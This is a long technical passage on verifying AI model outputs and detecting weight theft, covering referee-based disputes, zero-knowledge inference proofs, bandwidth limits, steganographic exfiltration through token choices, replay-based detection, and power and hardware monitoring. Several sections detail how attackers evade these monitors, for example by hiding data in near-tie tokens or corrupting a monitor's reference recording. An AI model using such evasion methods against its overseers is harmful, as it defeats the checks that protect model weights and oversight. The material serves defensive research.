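If correctly working machines produce bit-for-bit identical results, two machines can check each other, and a much weaker referee can settle their disagreements. When the two start from the same data and finish with different results, there must be a first operation where they had the same inputs but produced different outputs. The referee only needs to find that operation and repeat it.

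Verde applies this idea to neural networks, in training as well as inference. The client gives the same job to two providers and compares hashes of their results. If the hashes differ after a training run, the dispute proceeds in two phases:

1. Both providers send hashes of the model's state at regular intervals. The referee finds the first interval at whose end the hashes differ, and the providers rerun that part with more frequent hashes. They repeat this until the referee has identified a single training step.
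2. For that step, both send a hash for every operation, covering its inputs, outputs and settings. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ and asks both providers for the details.

The referee can often settle the dispute from the details without calculating anything, for example by finding that one provider used an operation that isn't in the agreed model or an input that doesn't match an earlier hash. If the providers agree on everything except the output, the referee repeats the operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client's own computer could be the referee. A dispute about a single answer needs only the second phase.

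With 20 hashes at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training run during a dispute. The main cost is paying two providers for every job, even when they agree. Arun and colleagues estimate that the total, including RepOps, is less than ten times the cost of an unchecked run.

A majority vote needs three machines to overrule one bad one. With a trusted referee, two providers are enough, because the honest one wins every dispute. But if both return the same wrong result, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore warn about providers that collude or suffer related faults, for example because they rent from the same data centre.

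### Zero-knowledge proofs

The methods so far require the verifier or a second provider to have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a customer or regulator, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights, which prevents the provider from switching to different weights later. It then sends a proof with each answer, and the verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

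Several of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which, like Freivalds' test, replaces a large calculation with a check at a random point. The prover claims that a polynomial g, added up over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables, gives a total T. An entry in a matrix product can be written as such a sum. The protocol deals with one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up g over all variables except the first and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ with one variable.
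2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = T.
3. The verifier picks a random number c. The prover must now show that g₁(c) is the correct total when the first variable equals c.

If T is false, the prover has to send a false g₁ to pass the second step. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random c almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim. After the last variable, the verifier needs only the value of g at one random point, which it can check against the commitment. A sum with a million terms takes 20 rounds. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers from a hash of its own messages, so it can send the whole proof at once.

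Non-linear functions don't fit this pattern, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a published table. The arithmetic also has to be exact. Sable, for example, works modulo a prime of about 2³¹, and Solberg had to bound every intermediate value, because a value that exceeded the prime would wrap around and could make a false calculation look correct.

#### Current proving times

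These proofs became much faster to produce in 2026. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the work of producing one at 10,000 or more times that of running the program. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete answers from two smaller models and reached 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. In November, Solberg published Sable, and Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype.

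| System | Model | Proving speed | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | About 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | About 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 17 to 21 seconds |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama 4 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve's speed comes from proving 24 requests together. Merbaum and colleagues, who compare FlashProve with their own system, cite a time of 58.8 seconds for a single proof of one next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

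Proofs still take a lot of computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running its integer model. At FlashProve's rate, proving a random 1% of answers would add 72% to 94% to a service's GPU time, while rerunning the same answers on a trusted machine would add about 1%, so a company that checks its own servers would probably do better to rerun answers. Proofs make more sense when the verifier is an outsider who must not see the weights.

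#### What the proofs cover

FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. By default it proves only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting covers every token in an answer but applies a looser standard. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Solberg, whose system competes with it, says that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that a truncated answer still passes as a shorter one. Infobae reports that Anthropic has warned that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

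Sable's proofs cover every token, the random sampling and the point where the answer stops, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. They are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He recommends Sable for open models and for verifiers, such as auditors, who can handle proofs of 106 to 477 MiB.

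The machine that produces a proof can be completely compromised, because altering the answer makes the proof fail. The verifier's program and the cryptography still have to be trusted. FlashProve's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove properties of the protocol and to build a slow reference verifier. The faster C++ verifier has no such proof, although the two verifiers agreed on every test. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

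Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model. A provider has to serve that version to its users, because the proof doesn't apply to answers from the floating-point original. The proof shows only that the committed model gave the answer, not that the model is safe.

### The methods compared

Costs in the table are relative to ordinary serving unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Cost | Chance that a wrong result passes | What must be trusted | Are the weights secret from the verifier? |
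|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun every answer with identical bits | Up to one extra run, plus slower arithmetic | None | The verifier | No |
| Rerun 1% of answers with identical bits | About 1% more computation, plus slower arithmetic | 99% for one altered answer, 5% for 300 | The verifier and its random choice of answers | No |
| Slalom | At best about 40% of an unprotected GPU's speed | Under 1 in 22 billion for a 50-layer network | The TEE, including the secrecy of its stored vectors | No, but they can be secret from the user |
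| Maverick | Almost none for the server; the user's computer does the non-linear work | Negligible; depends on how many entries it checks | The user's computer | No, they are public |
| Floating-point check with a tolerance | Depends on the method | High for errors within the tolerance, low for large ones | The verifier and the runs used to set the tolerance | No |
| Verde | At least two full runs; under ten times an unchecked run | None if one provider is honest; certain if all return the same wrong result | The referee and at least one provider | No |
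| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Negligible, for the tokens it covers | The verifier's program and the cryptography | Yes |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the time of its integer model | About 1 in 10³¹ | The verifier's program and the cryptography | No, they leak over many proofs |

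## Limiting and detecting stolen weights in outbound traffic

Checking a model's arithmetic protects the integrity of its output but does not stop theft of the weights, because a server that computes every answer correctly can still send a copy of them to a thief. The simplest obstacle is the size of that copy. A model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each fills 1 terabyte (TB). If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, sending the copy takes about 12 days. At 10 kB per second, it takes over three years.

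The limit on outbound traffic works the same way whether the attacker got in through firmware, a compiler or a stolen password. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model outputs, uses information theory to explain that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't steal more than 10 GB of anything.

### Limits at the gateway

The inference server can't enforce its own limit on outbound data, because an attacker who controls its operating system or network card could remove the limit. A separate gateway has to count the outgoing bytes and slow or block anything above the limit. The gateway doesn't need to interpret the traffic, so its program can be short enough to inspect closely. The limit also fails if data can leave by another route, such as a management controller with its own network port.

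Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and experimental, and gives no figures. The company expected to lower them over time until a thief who had compromised many of its other systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out what data was leaving its internal systems, which it says helped it detect attacks. It saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. But the limits are part of a security standard that does not cover nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders, who are the most likely to tamper with hardware or firmware.

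### How compression shortens a theft

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models to run them faster, usually by a factor of two to four. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, showed that a thief can compress them much more, because a stolen model doesn't have to run well immediately and the thief can repair the damage with some extra training.

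Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original, to repair the damage from compression. The repaired model scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, although 1.15 bits per weight is closer to 14-fold. With 14-fold compression, the 12-day theft takes about 20 hours and the three-year theft takes 83 days.

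The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B's score on the same test fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B. This estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because the researchers didn't run full evaluations of the compressed model.

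One estimate of the length of a theft in days is T = M × c / (E × N × s). M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, the assumed upper limits are 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth. The table shows the times at those limits.

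| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the chance of a successful text-only theft from about 0.25% to 83%. The daily chance is an assumption, and it would probably rise with the amount of hidden data. The difference between text and video depends less on this assumption. It supports the researchers' suggestion to generate images and sound on separate servers, so that the server with the language model sends out only text.

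The researchers also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress increased its compressed size by only 3% to 10%. A hidden watermark can show which server a stolen copy came from and when, though it doesn't prevent theft. The watermark took 0.1 seconds to add and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, repair in the compression experiment used a billion tokens, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

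### Why a public service needs more than a limit

A public AI service often sends out hundreds of gigabytes of legitimate data per day, so a limit high enough to avoid cutting off users could let 1 TB of weights out within days.

Compressing legitimate traffic lets the operator set a lower limit on outbound data. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a limit on the compressed size restricts a thief more than it restricts users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes a layered design in which a weaker model writes the full reply to the user, and the most capable model only answers the weaker model's questions, within a strict limit on the number of bits.

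Traffic within the limit can still carry stolen data through steganography, which is hiding information in ordinary-looking material. A language model often has several reasonable next words to choose from, and a compromised server could encode the data in those choices and send the replies to an account that the attacker controls. Each reply would read normally, so a filter that looks for long strings of numbers would miss the data. A filter that looks for improbable text would also miss it, because the attacker can stick to probable words.

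If a checker would accept any of |A| tokens at some position, the server's choice of token there conveys at most log₂|A| bits. That limit is 16 bits with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and no checker, one bit with two acceptable tokens, and zero with only one. The defender therefore wants a checker that accepts as few tokens as possible.

### Replay with the recorded seed

Fixing the random seed almost completely determines which token an honest server outputs. In a common method called the Gumbel-max trick, the software uses the seed to generate a random number for each possible token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed will pick the same token, except where rounding differences change the order of two close totals.

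Roy Rinberg and colleagues built a detection scheme on this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. It has five steps:

1. The server that connects users to the model logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the versions of the model and code.
2. A random process that the attacker can't predict selects some of the logged replies.
3. An isolated verifier runs each selected prompt and reply through its own copy of the model. At each position it uses the seed to work out which token an honest server would have picked.
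4. The verifier calculates how likely an honest server would have been to pick the token that was actually sent, allowing for rounding.
5. It flags tokens whose likelihood is too low, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

To calculate the likelihood, the verifier treats rounding as random noise in the totals. Suppose the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 1, the largest value the researchers tried. A token whose total is 1 below the winner's would overtake it about 24% of the time, while a token 3.5 below would do so less than 1% of the time. The verifier would accept the first token and might flag the second.

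About 0.1% of the honest tokens from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model still received the worst possible likelihood. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also checked how highly the model ranked each token before the random numbers were added. They call an unlikely token "suspicious" if it is among the model's top-ranked tokens and "dangerous" if it isn't. With a cutoff at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

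Random selection suits this task because a thief needs a huge number of replies. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one such reply. A sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them.

### The security game and its bound

Rinberg and colleagues define security through a game that begins with a random seed and a random string X of n bits, which stands for the weights. The attacker inside the server sees both and writes a reply of up to ℓ tokens. The checker then sees the seed and the reply, and if it flags the reply, the attacker loses. Otherwise, an accomplice outside, who also knows the seed, tries to reconstruct X from the reply.

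A checker is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest reply with probability at most α and no attacker's probability of success exceeds that of a blind guess, 2⁻ⁿ, by more than ε.

Theorem 5.1 applies to a checker that accepts a reply only if an honest server would produce it with probability at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) replies can pass. Each reply can stand for only one string, which gives

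ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

For example, if τ is 0.1 and a reply has 1,000 tokens, at most 2¹⁰⁰ different replies can pass, so each reply carries at most 100 bits. Sending 1 TB would take at least 80 billion replies. The bound holds for any encoding method.

The theorem is much less informative about false alarms. It limits their rate to α = |𝒯|^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ), where |𝒯| is the vocabulary size. This limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, whenever τ is below log₂|𝒯|. Any threshold τ that restricts the attacker is below that value, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate.

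The paper also derives tighter bounds for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possible token at only about 2% of positions, and usually just two. If the attacker also has little time to search for convenient replies, the limit is roughly 0.02 bits per token. The limit could be higher in practice, because an attacker might find prompts that produce more near ties. The paper's formula for an even stricter design gives 0.86 bits per token with the same figures. A stricter design can't let the attacker leak more data, so that formula probably contains an error.

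### A 200-fold slowdown

The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position, which gives an upper limit on how much data any attack could smuggle out, rather than simulating a particular attack. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the capacity remained, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long.

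The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The second figure is more likely to be right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in percent. The rate applies to each token, so 500-token replies would average five false flags each at 1%, but only one in every 20 replies at 0.01%. Even at the lower rate, a busy service would produce far too many flags to treat each one as an alarm.

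The paper also uses an ambiguous unit in its example of a theft, where a 1 TB model with "1000Gb" of traffic per day would take about one day to steal without the scheme and over 200 days with it. The example works only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the scheme.

If the theft took 200 days, the operator would have time to find the intruder, and the model might be out of date by the end. But the 200-day figure is for weights sent at full size. With the 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated on a small model, the theft would take about two weeks.

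The 200-fold figure also compares the scheme with no checks at all. If full capacity is 16 bits per token, 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. Brown and colleagues cite research that hid up to 5 bits per word in natural-looking text, or roughly 4 bits per token. Against a thief who has to write natural text anyway, the scheme therefore slows the theft by a factor of about 50.

Conditions in a real service may be less favourable than in these tests. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the replies split at about 5% of the points in the resulting tree of texts, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine. More variation in normal replies leaves more room to hide data. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, made the results slightly worse.

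### What has to be true

The bound depends on several assumptions about the system around the model.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verifier runs its code correctly | It can approve every reply, so only the bandwidth limit restricts the thief |
| The log is complete and nobody can alter it | The server can send one reply to the user and log a harmless one for checking |
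| The attacker can't predict or influence which replies the verifier checks | The attacker hides data only in replies that the verifier won't check |
| The attacker can't choose or influence the seeds | The attacker picks seeds that make honest replies carry the data, and every token passes |
| Every outgoing message answers a logged request | The server sends extra messages that nobody replays |
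| There are no side channels | Data leaves through, for example, the timing of replies, while the text passes every check |
| The verifier can't leak the weights | The thief takes the verifier's copy instead |

The researchers suggest storing hashes of the log's records on several independent systems, so that an attacker would have to change all of them. They also suggest running the verifier on separate hardware and, if need be, using an older version of the code from before the intrusion. The verifier's hardware and libraries should also differ from the server's, so that the two don't share a flaw.

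The paper's threat model lets outside users choose the seeds, which contradicts an appendix that says the attacker must have no influence over them. An operator should follow the appendix. The scheme can't detect a genuine model that reveals its own weights in its answers, because the replay would produce the same text.

Detection helps only if the operator acts on it. The gateway could hold each reply until it passes the check, and have the server generate a new one if it fails. The operator could also slow down accounts that receive many suspicious tokens, isolate the machines that produced them, and verify the identity of heavy users so that one thief can't open thousands of accounts.

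### Token-DiFR and TOPLOC

The likelihood score for the Gumbel-max trick is called Token-DiFR. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, including Rinberg, developed it at the same time in *DiFR* (2025) for the more general purpose of letting a customer check whether a provider used the promised model, precision and settings. The verifier tests whether rounding alone could explain the differences between the provider's tokens and its own. Rinberg and colleagues report that Token-DiFR can almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens. The provider doesn't have to send any extra data.

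TOPLOC instead compares the model's internal values. The provider records the largest values in the model's last hidden layer, along with their positions, and packs them into a compact fingerprint. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks that the values match. Internal values carry more information per token than the choice of token. Activation-DiFR, a related fingerprint method from Karvonen and colleagues, needed as few as two tokens to detect 4-bit compression.

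TOPLOC can help a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model, but it doesn't protect against weight theft, because a matching fingerprint doesn't show how the server chose the text. Token-DiFR mostly solves this problem by checking whether the seed would have produced the same words.

### Adding up evidence over many replies

Neither score determines when the operator should raise an alarm. An alarm on every bad token will eventually flag honest traffic, but if the operator waits for very strong evidence in a single reply, a patient thief can stay below that level indefinitely. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that combines weak evidence from many replies.

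The test looks for mismatches, which are tokens that differ from the ones the seed should have produced. Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, but honest mismatches mostly occur when the two highest totals are almost equal. The test therefore records whether a reply has a mismatch where these totals differ by at least a set amount.

The operator first uses trusted replies to estimate q, a cautious upper limit on how often this event occurs in honest traffic. The evidence starts at 1. After each reply, the test multiplies it by 1 + λ(1 − q) if the event occurred and by 1 − λq if it didn't. λ controls how much each reply changes the evidence, and the test sets it using only earlier replies.

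If q is 0.1 and λ is 4, a reply with the event multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and a reply without it multiplies the evidence by 0.6. If the server is honest and the event occurs in 10% of replies, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If a thief's activity raises the rate to 50%, the evidence grows about 2.8-fold every two replies and passes 200 after about 11 replies.

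The alarm goes off at 200. False alarms stay rare for the same reason that a gambler who starts with €1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching €200. Ville's inequality proves this for any quantity that can't be negative and isn't expected to grow, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5% over the whole life of the monitor. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they set q too low, which makes 1% in total. They run seven versions of the test with different gap sizes and average the evidence, so they don't have to guess which size will reveal a thief.

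#### Patient attackers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models against two kinds of attacker, drawing 1,000 sequences of 250 replies for each setting. An attacker who didn't know the seed couldn't tell which token the verifier expected, so they caused mismatches with wide gaps. The test caught this attacker in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. It raised no alarms on honest sequences.

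An attacker who knows the seed can choose to hide data only where the totals are nearly equal, where honest mismatches also occur. This slows the theft but makes it much harder to detect.

| Model | Caught at the lowest rate tested | Caught at the highest rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits per token) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% (0.010) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 1.7% (0.046) |
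| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They had more honest mismatches with wide gaps, which made it easier for the attacker to hide. Four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

The researchers also turned Rinberg and colleagues' classification into an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off in at least 98% of honest sequences and missed every attack by the attacker without the seed, whose tokens ranked too high to count as dangerous. The classification therefore doesn't work as a simple alarm, but Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine flags, and their limit on how much data can pass doesn't depend on any alarm.

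The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay similar to those used for calibration. If the server was already compromised during calibration, the test would treat the thief's activity as normal. The results also come from repeatedly sampling one set of 250 test replies per setting. The server handled one request at a time, so the results might differ on a busy service.

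The operator can withhold information the attacker needs. Keeping the seed outside the compromised software, for example by choosing tokens on an isolated component, would leave the attacker in the weaker position, in which the test caught every attack. The accomplice in these experiments also needed the model's scores for the leading candidate tokens, which several major providers no longer offer or are withdrawing. Withholding these scores would block the method used in the experiments, though a slower method could work from the text alone.

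A thief who hides 0.03 bits in each token would need about three years to send 1 TB through a service that produces 1 TB of text per day, or about two and a half months with 14-fold compression. But at the same rate, a thief who knows the seed could fit a 256-bit encryption key in about 30 replies of the length that Qwen3-30B-A3B produced. On that model, the test never caught such a thief within 250 replies. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key. An operator can reduce this risk by encrypting backups with keys that never reach an inference server.

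## Monitoring from outside, and the channels monitors miss

Replaying a server's answers works only if the log of those answers is complete and true. A compromised server that writes its own log can write false entries, and hashes stored elsewhere expose only changes made afterwards. Hardware readings have the same weakness. NVIDIA's GPUs report their power use, temperature and clock speed through a software interface called NVML. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that whoever controls this software could invent the readings, or replay those of an authorised job while a hidden one runs.

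Separate equipment avoids the problem if the attacker can't control it. Most research on such equipment is about helping inspectors detect whether a company or state is training a model in breach of an agreement. A company could also use it against an intruder in its own data centre. This is easier, because a dishonest operator can rewire the power supply but an intruder who broke in over the network can't.

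### What each instrument records

| Instrument | What it measures | What it can distinguish | How someone could deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Data on a cable between servers or out of the building | Amount and destination, and the content if it isn't encrypted | Use another route, encrypt the data, or hide it in permitted traffic |
| Power sensor | Electricity drawn by a chip, rack or building | Busy from idle, and often training from inference | Reshape the work, smooth the supply, or add an unmetered one |
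| Thermal sensor | Temperature of equipment, or heat leaving a room | Working machines from idle ones | Change the cooling, or run other work that gives off the same heat |
| Camera | Who enters, and what they open or move | Visible tampering, but not what a chip computes | Work out of view, or replace the footage |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Whether someone has opened a case | Opened cases from unopened ones | Forge the seal, or get in without breaking it |

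Network taps give the most detail, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that a tap between servers would have to handle around 100 GB per second, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. The tap therefore has to keep random samples or process the data as it arrives. Taps between individual accelerators would record more of the computation, but those links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second, and tapping them would require a redesign. Nobody has yet worked out how to show, from tapped data, that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared.

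With an active tap, which can also send data, the verifier can fill most of a cluster's memory with random data and then check that the cluster can return it. This leaves little room for a hidden model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that uses both passive and active taps to capture traffic for later checks, but it gives only a schematic design.

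Heat is a slow signal, because metal and coolant take time to warm up and cool down. It is most useful as a check on the power meter. If a building gives off more heat than its metered electricity could produce, it may have a hidden power cable or generator.

Cameras and enclosures protect the other instruments from tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site. Inspectors can also examine a random sample of enclosures, and the odds of catching tampering are calculated the same way as for spot checks of answers. If they examine 5% of the enclosures and someone has opened 20, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one of those 20, provided that opening an enclosure always leaves a trace.

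### Recognising training from a GPU's current

Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much an outside sensor can reveal about a GPU's work. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time, at about 10 million samples a second. Their 930 recordings covered 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other workloads such as sorting. A classifier labeled the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Always choosing the most common class would have scored 55%.

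Training is recognisable mainly because each step ends with an update to the weights. Memory speed probably limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less current. Nearly all the signal is below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a much simpler instrument might be enough.

The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The hardest disguise to detect hid short training updates in long stretches of inference, so that an update took up only about 1% of a recording. These updates used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. A classifier trained on the other three disguises caught this one 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in current raised this to at least 98%.

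These results come from one card, and the inference recordings covered only prompt reading. A chat service also spends much of its time generating text, which loads a GPU differently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One labelled all prompt reading as training. The other mostly avoided this mistake but missed a training job that shared the GPU with inference. A classifier can therefore do well in its original tests but fail on another operator's workload.

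#### Learning only the permitted work

Kimpson's own method learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. The test used a small model with 168 million parameters. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

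The monitor's weak point is its reference recording of permitted work. It sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of the recording's five-second windows exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 reference windows, training made up just over 5% of the total and raised the threshold to the level of training. The monitor then missed one hidden training run completely, but it appeared to be working well because it raised no false alarms.

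A verifier can test the monitor by running some training, but the test has to resemble the training an attacker would hide, because ordinary training still set off the corrupted monitor more than 99% of the time. A company that wants to detect intruders therefore has to make the reference recording on a machine it has good reason to believe is clean.

#### From the building's power meter

A power meter for a whole building can pick up a different sign of training. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs repeatedly compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes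 of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Varying the amount of work in each training step was the best disguise. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a day. This disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result in small training experiments. However, the power data were simulated. A battery large enough to flatten the building's load would also remove the rhythm.

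Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less optimistic about a related signal, the sudden change in power draw when many GPUs start or pause together. These changes reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1, but they think an operator could probably hide them easily, for example by adding servers gradually. The two assessments are compatible because an operator only occasionally has to hide a start-up, while the rhythm repeats at every training step.

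### How much work a power meter can miss

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation a GPU did, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an NVIDIA A100, depending mostly on the number format and the values being multiplied. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A dishonest operator could use this uncertainty as follows:

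1. The operator declares work that takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. The verifier has to accept a reading of up to 2.19 picojoules per operation as honest.
2. The operator runs the declared work with values that need only 1.10 picojoules, which saves 1.09 on each operation.
3. Hidden work in 8-bit integers takes about 0.51 picojoules per operation, so each declared operation saves enough energy for about two hidden ones. Reducing the GPU's idle power frees energy for more.
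4. The GPU is free for 58% of the time and does 8-bit work at twice its 16-bit speed. The hidden work can therefore equal 116% of everything the GPU could have done in the declared format.

The 116% is an upper limit that assumes every condition favours the operator, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the observed conditions. A power meter is therefore much more useful alongside reruns than alone. The researchers took their measurements from the GPU's own energy counter, which is fine in a laboratory but can't be trusted on a GPU that may be compromised.

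These power measurements are unlikely to reveal a server that hides stolen weights in its answers, because choosing one word over another takes almost no extra energy.

### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

Outside sensors give only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the monitor next to the accelerator instead. The idea, usually called flexHEG, came from Davidad, one of the paper's co-authors.

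A "guarantee processor" would sit between the accelerator and everything else, with access to all data and instructions going in or out. Without revealing the model, it could sign statements about the accelerator's work, for example that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation. It could also encrypt weights before they leave, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. This would block direct copying of the weights, but not data hidden in answers to users.

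A secure enclosure would hold the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open it, a separate circuit would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing statements. The circuit could also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor's firmware could also enforce rules. For example, it could stop the accelerator if its owner failed to install an update every three months.

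The 2025 report is a proposal. It states that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. It cites related technology, including confidential computing on GPUs and network cards that Amazon was developing to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

#### The case for separate hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives reasons not to rely on security features built into the accelerator. The same chip then has to run the work and check it, so improving security may delay the chip or slow it down. The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or factory, and often nobody can repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The report also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies.

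A separate monitor can be simpler and slower than an accelerator, and it can come from a supply chain the verifier trusts. Operators can also add one to existing servers. But separate monitors give less precise results, and precise monitoring might need one for every accelerator, or millions of devices. Researchers have also broken dedicated security hardware.

The report groups flexHEGs with separate monitors because the guarantee processor is its own chip. The report's objections to built-in features therefore only partly apply to flexHEGs. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the accelerator's designer to build the monitor, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the accelerator. External sensors are more practical for servers already in use.

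A monitor that can stop an accelerator also threatens availability. Whoever controlled its updates could shut down a whole data centre, so both proposals discuss requiring approval from several parties.

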